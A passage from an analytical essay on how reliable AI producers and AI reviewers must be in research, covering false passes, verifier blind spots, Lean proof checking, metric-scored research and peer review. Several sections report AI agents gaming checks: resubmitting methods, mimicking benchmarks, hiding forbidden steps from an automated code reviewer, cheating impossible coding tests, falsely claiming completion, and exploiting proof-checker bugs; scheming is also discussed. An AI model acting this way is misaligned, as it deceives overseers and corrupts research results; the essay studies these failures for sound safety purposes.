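Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should stop trying. They gave four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families up to 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and took the first program that passed the original tests. A correct program earned one point, an incorrect program that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and the score was zero if nothing passed. The score did not include the cost of computing.

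Without a penalty for false passes, there was no reason to stop making attempts. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. Later passes were more often wrong, and those beyond the limit lost more points than they gained.

On any one task, a program that passes the filter on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But the model solves the easy tasks early, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones. Its success rate on those is low, so a program that passes the same filter is less likely to be correct.

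The researchers built a simple theoretical model of this and fitted it to their data. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program at each attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests passed every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. In this model, a program that passes at the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a program that passes at the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. If the second attempt also fails, a program that passes at the third is correct 42% of the time.

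If a false pass does ten times as much harm as a success does good, using a passing program is worthwhile only when more than 91% of passing programs are correct. Llama 3.1 8B's passing programs fall below that threshold even on the first attempt, so the best number of attempts is zero. The theoretical model gives zero for almost all the language models that Stroebl and colleagues studied. These results are calculated from fitted values, because the penalties in the experiment only went up to eight. False passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

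*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed one of its solutions. Human experts then judged a sample of the passing solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% and 7% |
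| 3–4 | 35% | 18% and 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% and 13% |

Both AI judges found the rise, but in nearly every group they missed at least half of the errors the experts saw. Some of these solutions may have reached the right final answer through bad reasoning. A verifier that checks only the answer would pass such solutions, but they would be failures in research, where the reasoning is usually the point.

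When a research problem has resisted many attempts, an answer that passes the filter deserves more suspicion than the filter's average record suggests. This is another reason to check OpenAI's claim that nearly all its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. The same manuscript would be less credible if it were the only one of a thousand attempts to pass an imperfect reviewer.

### Raising the pass mark

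Many AI reviewers give a score, so their users can try to reduce false passes by accepting only the highest-scoring work. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how far this can go. Raising the pass mark lowers both *t* and *f*, and plotting *t* against *f* at each pass mark gives the reviewer's ROC curve. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted work depends on the ratio of *t* to *f* at the strictest end of that curve.

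If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, a high enough pass mark will accept only correct answers. But if wrong answers appear among the top scores in a fixed proportion to correct ones, raising the mark further won't increase the share of accepted answers that are correct. For that share to reach 95% with the 1% producer, a correct answer would have to be about 1,900 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the strictest mark.

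Results from a few attempts do not show which case applies. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the error curve, any accuracy after a few attempts is compatible with any accuracy after many, from complete failure to perfection. They saw a milder version of this in an experiment with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Two verifiers of different sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, gave the same accuracy when the producer made few attempts, but their accuracies diverged as the number of attempts grew.

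A very low false-pass rate is also hard to measure directly. To be 95% confident that a reviewer passes no more than 0.05% of flawed works, someone would need to test it on about 6,000 works known to be flawed and see it reject them all. The flaws in those works would also have to resemble the errors of the producer it will review.

Choosing the highest-scoring attempt has the same limits. It can beat choosing at random among the answers that passed if the reviewer's highest scores are its most reliable. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many AI verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge.

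A rare blind spot in a reviewer can spoil its top scores. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains a flaw that always earns the highest possible score, above any correct work. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10 attempts will almost never select a flawed one, but someone who picks from 10,000 will do so about 63% of the time, and from 100,000 practically always. The reviewer's average false-pass rate could still be excellent. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes a similar point about scores that reward a robot's controller in training or decide whether it may carry out an action. Both uses amount to searching for places where the score is wrong, so one rare region of wrong scores can make the score unusable.

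Adding more reviewers may not expose a flaw, because they can share a blind spot. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

### Training a producer to pass

Suppose a producer makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct. A reviewer that passes all 100 correct attempts and 90 of the 900 wrong ones has a false-pass rate of 10%, and 53% of what it passes is correct. Selecting outputs this way leaves the producer unchanged, but training it on the reviewer's verdicts can make the reviewer less able to catch the producer's errors.

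Suppose the producer is now trained to make only work that the reviewer passes. Dorner and colleagues prove that in an idealised form of reinforcement learning, where the reward is whether the reviewer passes the work, the trained producer's output approaches the part of its old output that the reviewer passed. Its success rate rises from 10% to 53%, but the reviewer misses every remaining error, so the false-pass rate is now 100%. Someone who put the new success rate and the old false-pass rate into the formula would expect 92% of passed works to be correct, but the true figure would still be 53%.

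Real training can turn out better or worse than this. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that errors the verifier detects become rarer during training while the others persist. It adds that feeding accepted work back to a model as examples teaches the model those undetected errors, which could then become more common than they were among the passing attempts at the start. But a producer that learns better methods from the verdicts might also make fewer of the errors its reviewer cannot detect.

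The type of error seems to matter more than the rate. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random wrong verdicts mostly slow a model's learning, but if the model can learn to trigger wrong verdicts, its progress stalls or collapses. It also cautions that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a model in training produces exploitable errors, though nobody had measured this directly.

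Some blind spots are easy to predict from what a reviewer checks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested verifiers on pairs of explanations, one better supported than the other. A verifier that checked only the final decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, about chance, because good and bad explanations reached the same decision. Training against this verifier would not reward a producer for supporting its decisions properly.

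A reviewer that guides a proof or an analysis step by step can do damage before the work is finished. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that apparently harmless errors in judging partial work can grow into complete failures as the work continues. A final reviewer sees only what the step-by-step reviewer has kept through many rounds of selection.

The natural safeguard is to keep the final check separate from whatever trained the producer or chose among its attempts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* recommends a verifier whose failures differ from the producer's, and predicts that the blind spot will grow as the producer improves. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the errors their filter missed only because someone had written a second, larger set of tests. A laboratory that trains its producer against its best AI reviewer would need another reviewer at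 least as good, with different weaknesses, to find what the first one missed.

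## How the means of checking differ between kinds of research

How often a producer can fail and still be useful depends on how well its failures can be detected and discarded. A computer can check a formal proof almost perfectly, using very little compute. There is no such test for a philosophical argument, and people who have thought about one for years often still disagree about it. Most research is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a philosophical argument.

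### Formally checked mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof the next day.

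A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The communities ran several checkers on Alpöge's proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers used an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how an AI model can find a bug in the software around the kernel and make a proof look accepted when the kernel has not properly checked it.

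The false-pass rate is so close to zero that the producer's record hardly matters, and the certificate would be just as reliable if Claude had written a million failed proofs first.

Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a textbook theorem: a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. In the correct formal version, some point *x* in the set has a value at least as high as every other point *y*. If the formaliser forgets to require that the set is non-empty, the theorem is false. If the formaliser reverses the order and writes that for every *y* there is some *x* with a value at least as high, the theorem is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself, and Lean would accept a proof of one or two lines.

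People had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verifiers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, not an easier one.

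People need to check each problem's formal statement only once, however many proofs a producer attempts. But a mistake they miss affects every attempt, and a producer is most likely to succeed on problems that such mistakes have made easy. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open problems and misstate ten of them in ways that make them easy. If a producer solves those ten and 2% of the others, about a third of the problems it solves will be misstated, even though every proof is valid.

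Misstatements are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed each one manually. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the formalisation was faithful but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection consisting mainly of open problems, contained 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had received 511 corrections.

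The AI auditors were useful here without being sole reviewers, since people went through their findings and decided what to fix. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tried to build a more reliable automatic check. They combined the judgements of AI models with two mechanical tests. One test evaluates a formula at sample points, and the other looks for theorems that are empty, for example because their assumptions contradict each other. Their counts give these rates, with GPT-5.5 on its own for comparison:

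| Test set | Catch rate, combined check | Catch rate, GPT-5.5 | False alarms, combined check | False alarms, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 98% | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| Graduate mathematics | 97% | 91% | 38% | 11% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 93% | 87% | 15% | 8% |

Bad labels inflate the false-alarm rates. Experts who reviewed the flagged statements in the graduate set found real defects in 61 that had been labelled correct.

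One error in the first set shows what the mechanical tests add. A known result describes certain zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, listed in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed them in order of increasing real part. No such list can exist, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Only the test for empty theorems caught the mistake, while Lean accepted the proof and every AI judge in the comparison passed the statement as faithful.

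### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about what the problem was, which Lean cannot settle. In September 2026, the company published a 166-page paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean. The theorem says that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the equations break down. OpenAI says that this resolves the Millennium Prize problem by establishing statement C, one of the options in the official formulation. Liu considers it a different problem from the unforced one that most people have in mind.

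On whether the formal and informal versions match, Liu cites the critics Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026). In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but object that it does not show the *paper's proof* to be correct, because the Lean proof sometimes takes a different route. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. The critics do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code is no evidence that its arguments are right.

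A school-level example shows how a formal proof can hide an error in the argument it is meant to check. GPT-6 Astra was given a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

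Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is provably harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translations of real papers go wrong.

The filter therefore worked for anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper must check it or use the Lean version. So step 2 of the four-step argument holds more firmly in formal mathematics than anywhere else, though only for theorems, not the explanations that come with them.

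Formal proof checking also works only where people can state the theorem in a formal language. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent papers from the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal, by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. They placed 74 in the two hardest categories and formalised none of those. Mathlib still lacks basic definitions in areas such as symplectic geometry, so a producer working there depends on people or AI reviewers to read its proofs.

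### Research scored by a metric

In much machine-learning research, researchers filter ideas by training a model, running a test and seeing whether the score went up. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows how much an AI producer can do with such a filter.

The producers were agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share the method had closed of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect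 performance.

The agents proposed about 1,660 methods across the ten failures. The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). About one proposal in 166 was the best for its failure, but the rest cost little because an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

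Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best methods outperformed these ideas, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each human idea was a single attempt, while the agents' best methods were usually chosen from more than a hundred attempts. The result shows how much a producer gains from a metric, but not that its typical idea is better than a researcher's.

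A score can also rise without the work getting any better. If a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 due to chance, someone who submits it 20 times and reports the best result can expect to report about 54. Some of the agents tried this by resubmitting an unchanged method. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% of them for cheating.

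The true share of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, which counts only what the monitoring caught. The reviewer that approved the code was itself built on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents. Chen and colleagues therefore used checks that did not depend on catching cheats. A method's combined score was zero unless it improved every benchmark. They also hid another benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The gains carried over to larger models and to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

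Agents in an earlier Anthropic experiment found subtler ways to raise a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time when trained on correct answers, reaching 75% earns a score of 0.75.

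The researchers chose the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer because it was hard to game. Two of them spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Two other tasks were easier to game. In one, the strong model had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. The agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could label the answers without any teacher. In the other, which used computer programs, they worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Both tricks raise the score, but neither shows how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. Capping submissions stopped such tricks only when the cap was extreme, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

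A gain made without cheating can also fail to carry over to another model. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better ideas to a much larger Anthropic model, the result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they implemented the idea badly, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

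In research scored by a metric, a low success rate is good enough as long as the score tracks what people care about. People can build a metric once and use it for every attempt, as they can with a formal statement. But a metric is nearly always an approximation, whereas a formal statement is either faithful or not. A producer that makes many attempts has many chances to find where the metric is wrong. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, where reviewing now has to happen.

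### Experimental and statistical research

A single experiment can mislead by chance, so the standard check is to repeat it. This can work even if the producer is usually wrong. Suppose a producer proposes 1,000 hypotheses, ten of which are true. Each experiment has an 80% chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, and researchers repeat only the experiments with positive results.

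| Round | Experiments | True effects that pass | False effects that pass | Share of passing effects that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Second | 58 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Third | 9 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

The 67 repeat experiments raise the share of true effects from 14% to 98%. But the whole process takes 1,067 experiments, or about 208 for each true effect that survives. If each experiment needs ten minutes of computing, a producer with a 1% success rate is worth running. If each is a two-year trial with patients, nobody could afford to test that producer's ideas, however cheaply it generates them. In the break-even formula, *r* now includes the cost of an experiment, so *p\** rises as experiments get more expensive.

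The figures in the table also hold only if chance is the only source of error. A badly calibrated instrument or an unfair comparison produces the same error in every repetition. If ten of the false hypotheses looked true because of such a flaw, all ten would pass all three rounds, and only about a third of the surviving effects would be true.

Someone has to notice such a flaw by examining the design, or someone else has to test the hypothesis in a different way. An AI reviewer could help examine designs even if it misses many flaws, for example by choosing which results deserve an expensive repetition.

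How well science corrects itself in the long run varies by field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that repeated testing works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Even physics can be slow to correct its errors. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If a producer generates plausible results much faster than a field can test them, other researchers may build on many errors before anyone finds them.

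### Conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they use experiments and other established methods. In conceptual research, they cannot rely on experiments or formal proof and must simply think about the question. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

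If there is no way to tell good conceptual work from bad, all of it gets accepted, so 95% of the accepted work will be correct only if the producer is right 95% of the time. The producer can therefore no longer be useful at low reliability.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to trust such work. One is to evaluate the output, by reading the argument and looking for mistakes. In scalable oversight, people use AI systems to help them judge work they could not judge alone. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far this can go, and he finds it hard to see how it would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

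The other way is to evaluate the process that produced the output. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can still ask how often the doctor has been right before. Similarly, people can measure how an AI system performs on tasks with known answers, study how its behaviour carries over between kinds of tasks, or examine its internal workings. Most evaluation combines both approaches.

Evaluating the process does not make low reliability acceptable, because a track record justifies trusting someone's work only if it shows that they are nearly always right. The record must also be a good guide to how they perform on tasks that nobody can check. A system that is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal, might do honest work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith therefore considers it especially important to detect and prevent scheming.

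Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on AI alignment could go badly wrong even if no system is scheming. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the work of making the next, more capable generation safe. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is not to be scheming. Producing one involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

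One of these tasks is judging what the available tests show about the property that matters. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

Another difficulty is combining evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would miss a scheming system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that such a system passes all five is 1 in 100,000. But if all five tests work only under the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 1 in 20. An assessment that treated the tests as independent would then understate this chance by a factor of at least 5,000, even if each test's claimed miss rate were correct.

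Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more undetected ones from AI agents. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the system that it is being tested. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments needed to show that a very capable system is safe.

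In other fields, later work often exposes an error, but in AI research the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

The paper's evidence about current systems supports only part of this. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. AI producers can therefore present failures as successes. But people could tell what had happened on these tasks, so the figures don't measure how often errors go unnoticed in conceptual work. Measuring that directly would require a way of checking that conceptual work lacks.

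Chen and colleagues answer the paper with experiments on different tasks. They use a benchmark to determine whether a method works, so an error does not pass just because it convinces a person. This is a good reply for failures that people already know how to measure. But someone must still judge what a better benchmark score implies about a more capable system in the real world, which is the first of the hard tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

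Carlsmith, who wrote before either paper, is more optimistic about the whole plan. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people should be able to automate and evaluate reasonably well. They could then use large amounts of this automated research to improve how they evaluate conceptual research. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether AI assistance helps non-experts judge answers in fields where experts know the truth. The methods that worked best could then help people judge questions where nobody knows the truth.

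His other main reason is that alignment researchers do not face this problem alone. Companies that want to automate other kinds of research also need to evaluate the results, so they have a commercial motive to work on the problem. Until they succeed, it will also slow the development of more capable systems. He finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may matter less and the solutions may arrive too late.

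Bowkis and colleagues are closer to Carlsmith than their paper's title suggests. They also see scalable oversight and generalisation from easier tasks as the leading options, but they think both have serious unsolved problems. The crux is whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. Carlsmith's order of work seems right because experiments can at least reveal methods that fail on the easier questions, though they cannot show that the remaining methods work on the harder ones.

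An unreliable producer of conceptual research can still be useful when its best ideas are easy to recognise. A counterexample to a philosophical claim may take years to find but only minutes to confirm, so a philosopher could reasonably read fifty bad ones to get one that works. But if she has to rely on a conclusion she cannot check, the producer must be as reliable as a sole reviewer would need to be.

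## How much a reviewer must catch for each job it might be given

Step 3 of the four-step argument is that a reviewer needs a very high catch rate before anyone can rely on its approval. The rate it needs depends on how much damage a missed flaw does and on whether anyone else is looking for it. Some reviewing jobs require a rate well over 99%, but in others a reviewer can miss most flaws and still be worth using.

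### Acting on approval alone

Let *V* be the value of accepting a sound work and *L* the loss from accepting a seriously flawed one, and count a rejected work as zero. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is *a*, a submission has a chance (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) of being sound and approved, and a chance *b*(1 − *d*) of being flawed and approved. Acting on the approvals of a sole reviewer therefore gains an average of

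(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)*V* − *b*(1 − *d*)*L*

per submission. This is zero or more when

*d* ≥ 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)*V*/(*bL*)

The right-hand side is the reviewing threshold *d\** for this job. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it comes to:

| Flaw base rate | *L* = *V* | *L* = 10*V* | *L* = 100*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no minimum | 14.5% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 90.5% | 99.05% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 98.9% | 99.89% |
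| 99% | 99.0% | 99.90% | 99.99% |

When half the submissions are flawed, the required catch rate ranges from 5% to 99%, depending on the stakes. The bottom row shows the raw output of a producer that succeeds 1% of the time, where the reviewer must catch about 99% of flaws even if passing a flawed result does no more harm than a sound result does good.

A reviewer can satisfy the two lowest entries without doing better than a policy of accepting everything. One that rejects 5% of flawed works and 5% of sound ones is no better than choosing at random. It reaches the threshold only because accepting everything would break even when half the works are sound and *L* equals *V*. With a base rate of 10% and the same stakes, accepting everything is already profitable, so there is no minimum. A reviewer then improves on that policy only if the losses it prevents by catching flaws exceed the value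 of the sound work it rejects, which requires *d* > *a*(1 − *b*)*V*/(*bL*), or *d* above 45% in this case.

The loss *L* is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A flaw in a paper that nobody builds on wastes a few readers' time. A flaw in a drug trial can harm patients, and a flaw in the kind of safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

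An organisation can also keep *L* small by letting the reviewer act alone only where mistakes do little damage. Meta seems to do this with software changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post, reports that an AI system called Risk Aware Diff Auto Review had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. These changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. The comparison is weak evidence of a high catch rate if the system approves mainly low-risk changes, as its name implies, because those changes would have caused few incidents under human review too.

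### Taking over from a human reviewer

An editor who already relies on human reviewers may only want to know whether an AI reviewer would do worse. Let *d*ₕ be the human catch rate and *h* the cost of a human review. If the two have the same false-alarm rate and the AI costs almost nothing, switching saves *h* per submission and loses *b*(*d*ₕ − *d*)*L*. It pays when

*d* ≥ *d*ₕ − *h*/(*bL*)

Suppose half of a journal's submissions are seriously flawed. Each flawed paper it publishes wastes 200 hours of readers' time, and each sound one saves them 20. Its human reviewers spend 12 hours on each submission, reject 5% of the sound papers and catch 60% of the flawed ones. An AI reviewer with the same false-alarm rate could replace them if it caught 48% of the flawed ones. To be worth relying on alone, it would have to catch 90.5%.

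The human reviewers also fall well short of that second standard. On these figures, the journal loses about 42 hours per submission with human reviewers, and would lose as many with an AI reviewer that caught 48%. An AI reviewer can therefore fairly replace a human one even though nobody should act on either one's approval.

In an experiment published in 1998, editors of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested how many errors human reviewers catch. They took a paper that was ready for publication, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. A few reviewers noticed four or five of the weaknesses, more noticed one or two, and quite a lot noticed none.

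*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. The reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training made only a slight difference.

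Reviewers may be no better at catching real errors than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, as saying that "if peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market."

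Science manages with reviewers like these partly because other people also look for errors. Authors check their own work to protect their reputations, which lowers *b*. If only 10% of submissions are seriously flawed and a false pass does ten times as much harm as a sound paper does good, a catch rate of 14.5% is enough. Editors usually consult several reviewers. Readers also find errors after publication, which lowers *L*. If a flaw does 100*V* of harm when nobody notices it, but readers notice 95% of such flaws before anyone relies on them, the expected loss is 5*V*. With half of submissions flawed, the required catch rate falls from 99% to 81%.

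AI producers could weaken each of these protections. If they raised the share of flawed submissions from 10% to 50%, the required catch rate in the case above would rise from 14.5% to 90.5%, even if human reviewers worked as well as before. Human reviewers might also do worse, because they would have more to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Jessica Hullman writes in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the machine-learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. She describes a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers make noisier decisions and authors respond by submitting sloppier papers that might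 be accepted by luck.

Matching human reviewers is a reasonable standard for an AI reviewer only while the rest of the system can cope with the errors that people miss. An AI reviewer that met this standard could therefore be good enough when a journal adopted it and inadequate a few years later.

### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

The *BMJ* figures are counts of errors found, and a reviewer who misses most of the errors in a paper may still reject it. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the paper with eight errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three flaws and offered to look for more, but the journal never asked her to. She would score at most three out of eight on a count of errors, even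 though she had recognized that the paper was unsound.

Greenhalgh suspects that many reviewers did the same. If so, the planted-error studies underestimate how often reviewers stop a bad paper. If each reviewer in the second study had an independent 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors in the first paper, about 95% of them would have found at least one.

But early stopping cannot explain all the misses, because in Schroter and colleagues' trial, the reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. For example, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned the biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was the error caught most often, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they found. The standard deviation was 1.9, compared with about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance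 of catching each error, so the share who found nothing was probably well above 5%.

A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw, but must catch every fatal flaw to certify it. Suppose a paper has three fatal flaws and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each. The reviewer will find at least one of them 99% of the time, but all three only 51% of the time. If the authors correct only what the reviewer reports, about half of such papers will still contain a fatal flaw after revision.

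A reviewer that has overlooked a flaw once is likely to overlook it again, because that flaw is probably harder to see than the others. Further readings by the same reviewer are therefore likely to help less than they would if each were a fresh chance to find every remaining flaw. With fresh chances, 88% of the papers would be free of all three flaws after two readings, and 98% after three.

A paper that has been through revision may have only one flaw left, and this reviewer then has a 20% chance of missing it. So the share of flawed papers it catches falls as the papers have fewer flaws. Testing a reviewer on papers with several serious errors each will overstate its reliability on papers that are nearly ready to publish.

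Someone who doubts an objection can check it. If a reviewer says equation 7 has the wrong sign, the author can look at equation 7. An approval doesn't point to a specific part of the paper, so she could check it only by reviewing the paper again.

A reviewer that finds flaws is therefore a producer of objections, and the break-even formula for producers applies to it. If an author needs 15 minutes to check an objection, and a genuine one saves her 10 hours of later work, the objections are worth checking if more than 2.5% of them are genuine. Such a reviewer can be useful even if most of its objections are wrong and it misses most of the flaws in a paper. Step 3 of the argument applies to it only when people start to treat a lack of objections as approval.

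### Comments that somebody checks

OpenAI built an AI reviewer for software on this principle. It reads proposed changes to a program and comments on possible bugs, and the developer decides what to do about each comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the rule they used to decide which comments are worth making. If a comment is correct with probability *P*, a correct one saves *S*, checking it costs *R* and a wrong one does further damage *F*, its expected benefit is

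*PS* − *R* − (1 − *P*)*F*

The comment is worth making when *P* is greater than (*R* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). If *F* is zero, this is the producer's break-even condition without the term for generation. For a comment that takes ten minutes to check and could save two hours, the minimum *P* is then about 8%. If each wrong comment also wastes another half an hour, for example because the developer loses trust in the reviewer and starts to skip its comments, the minimum rises to 27%.

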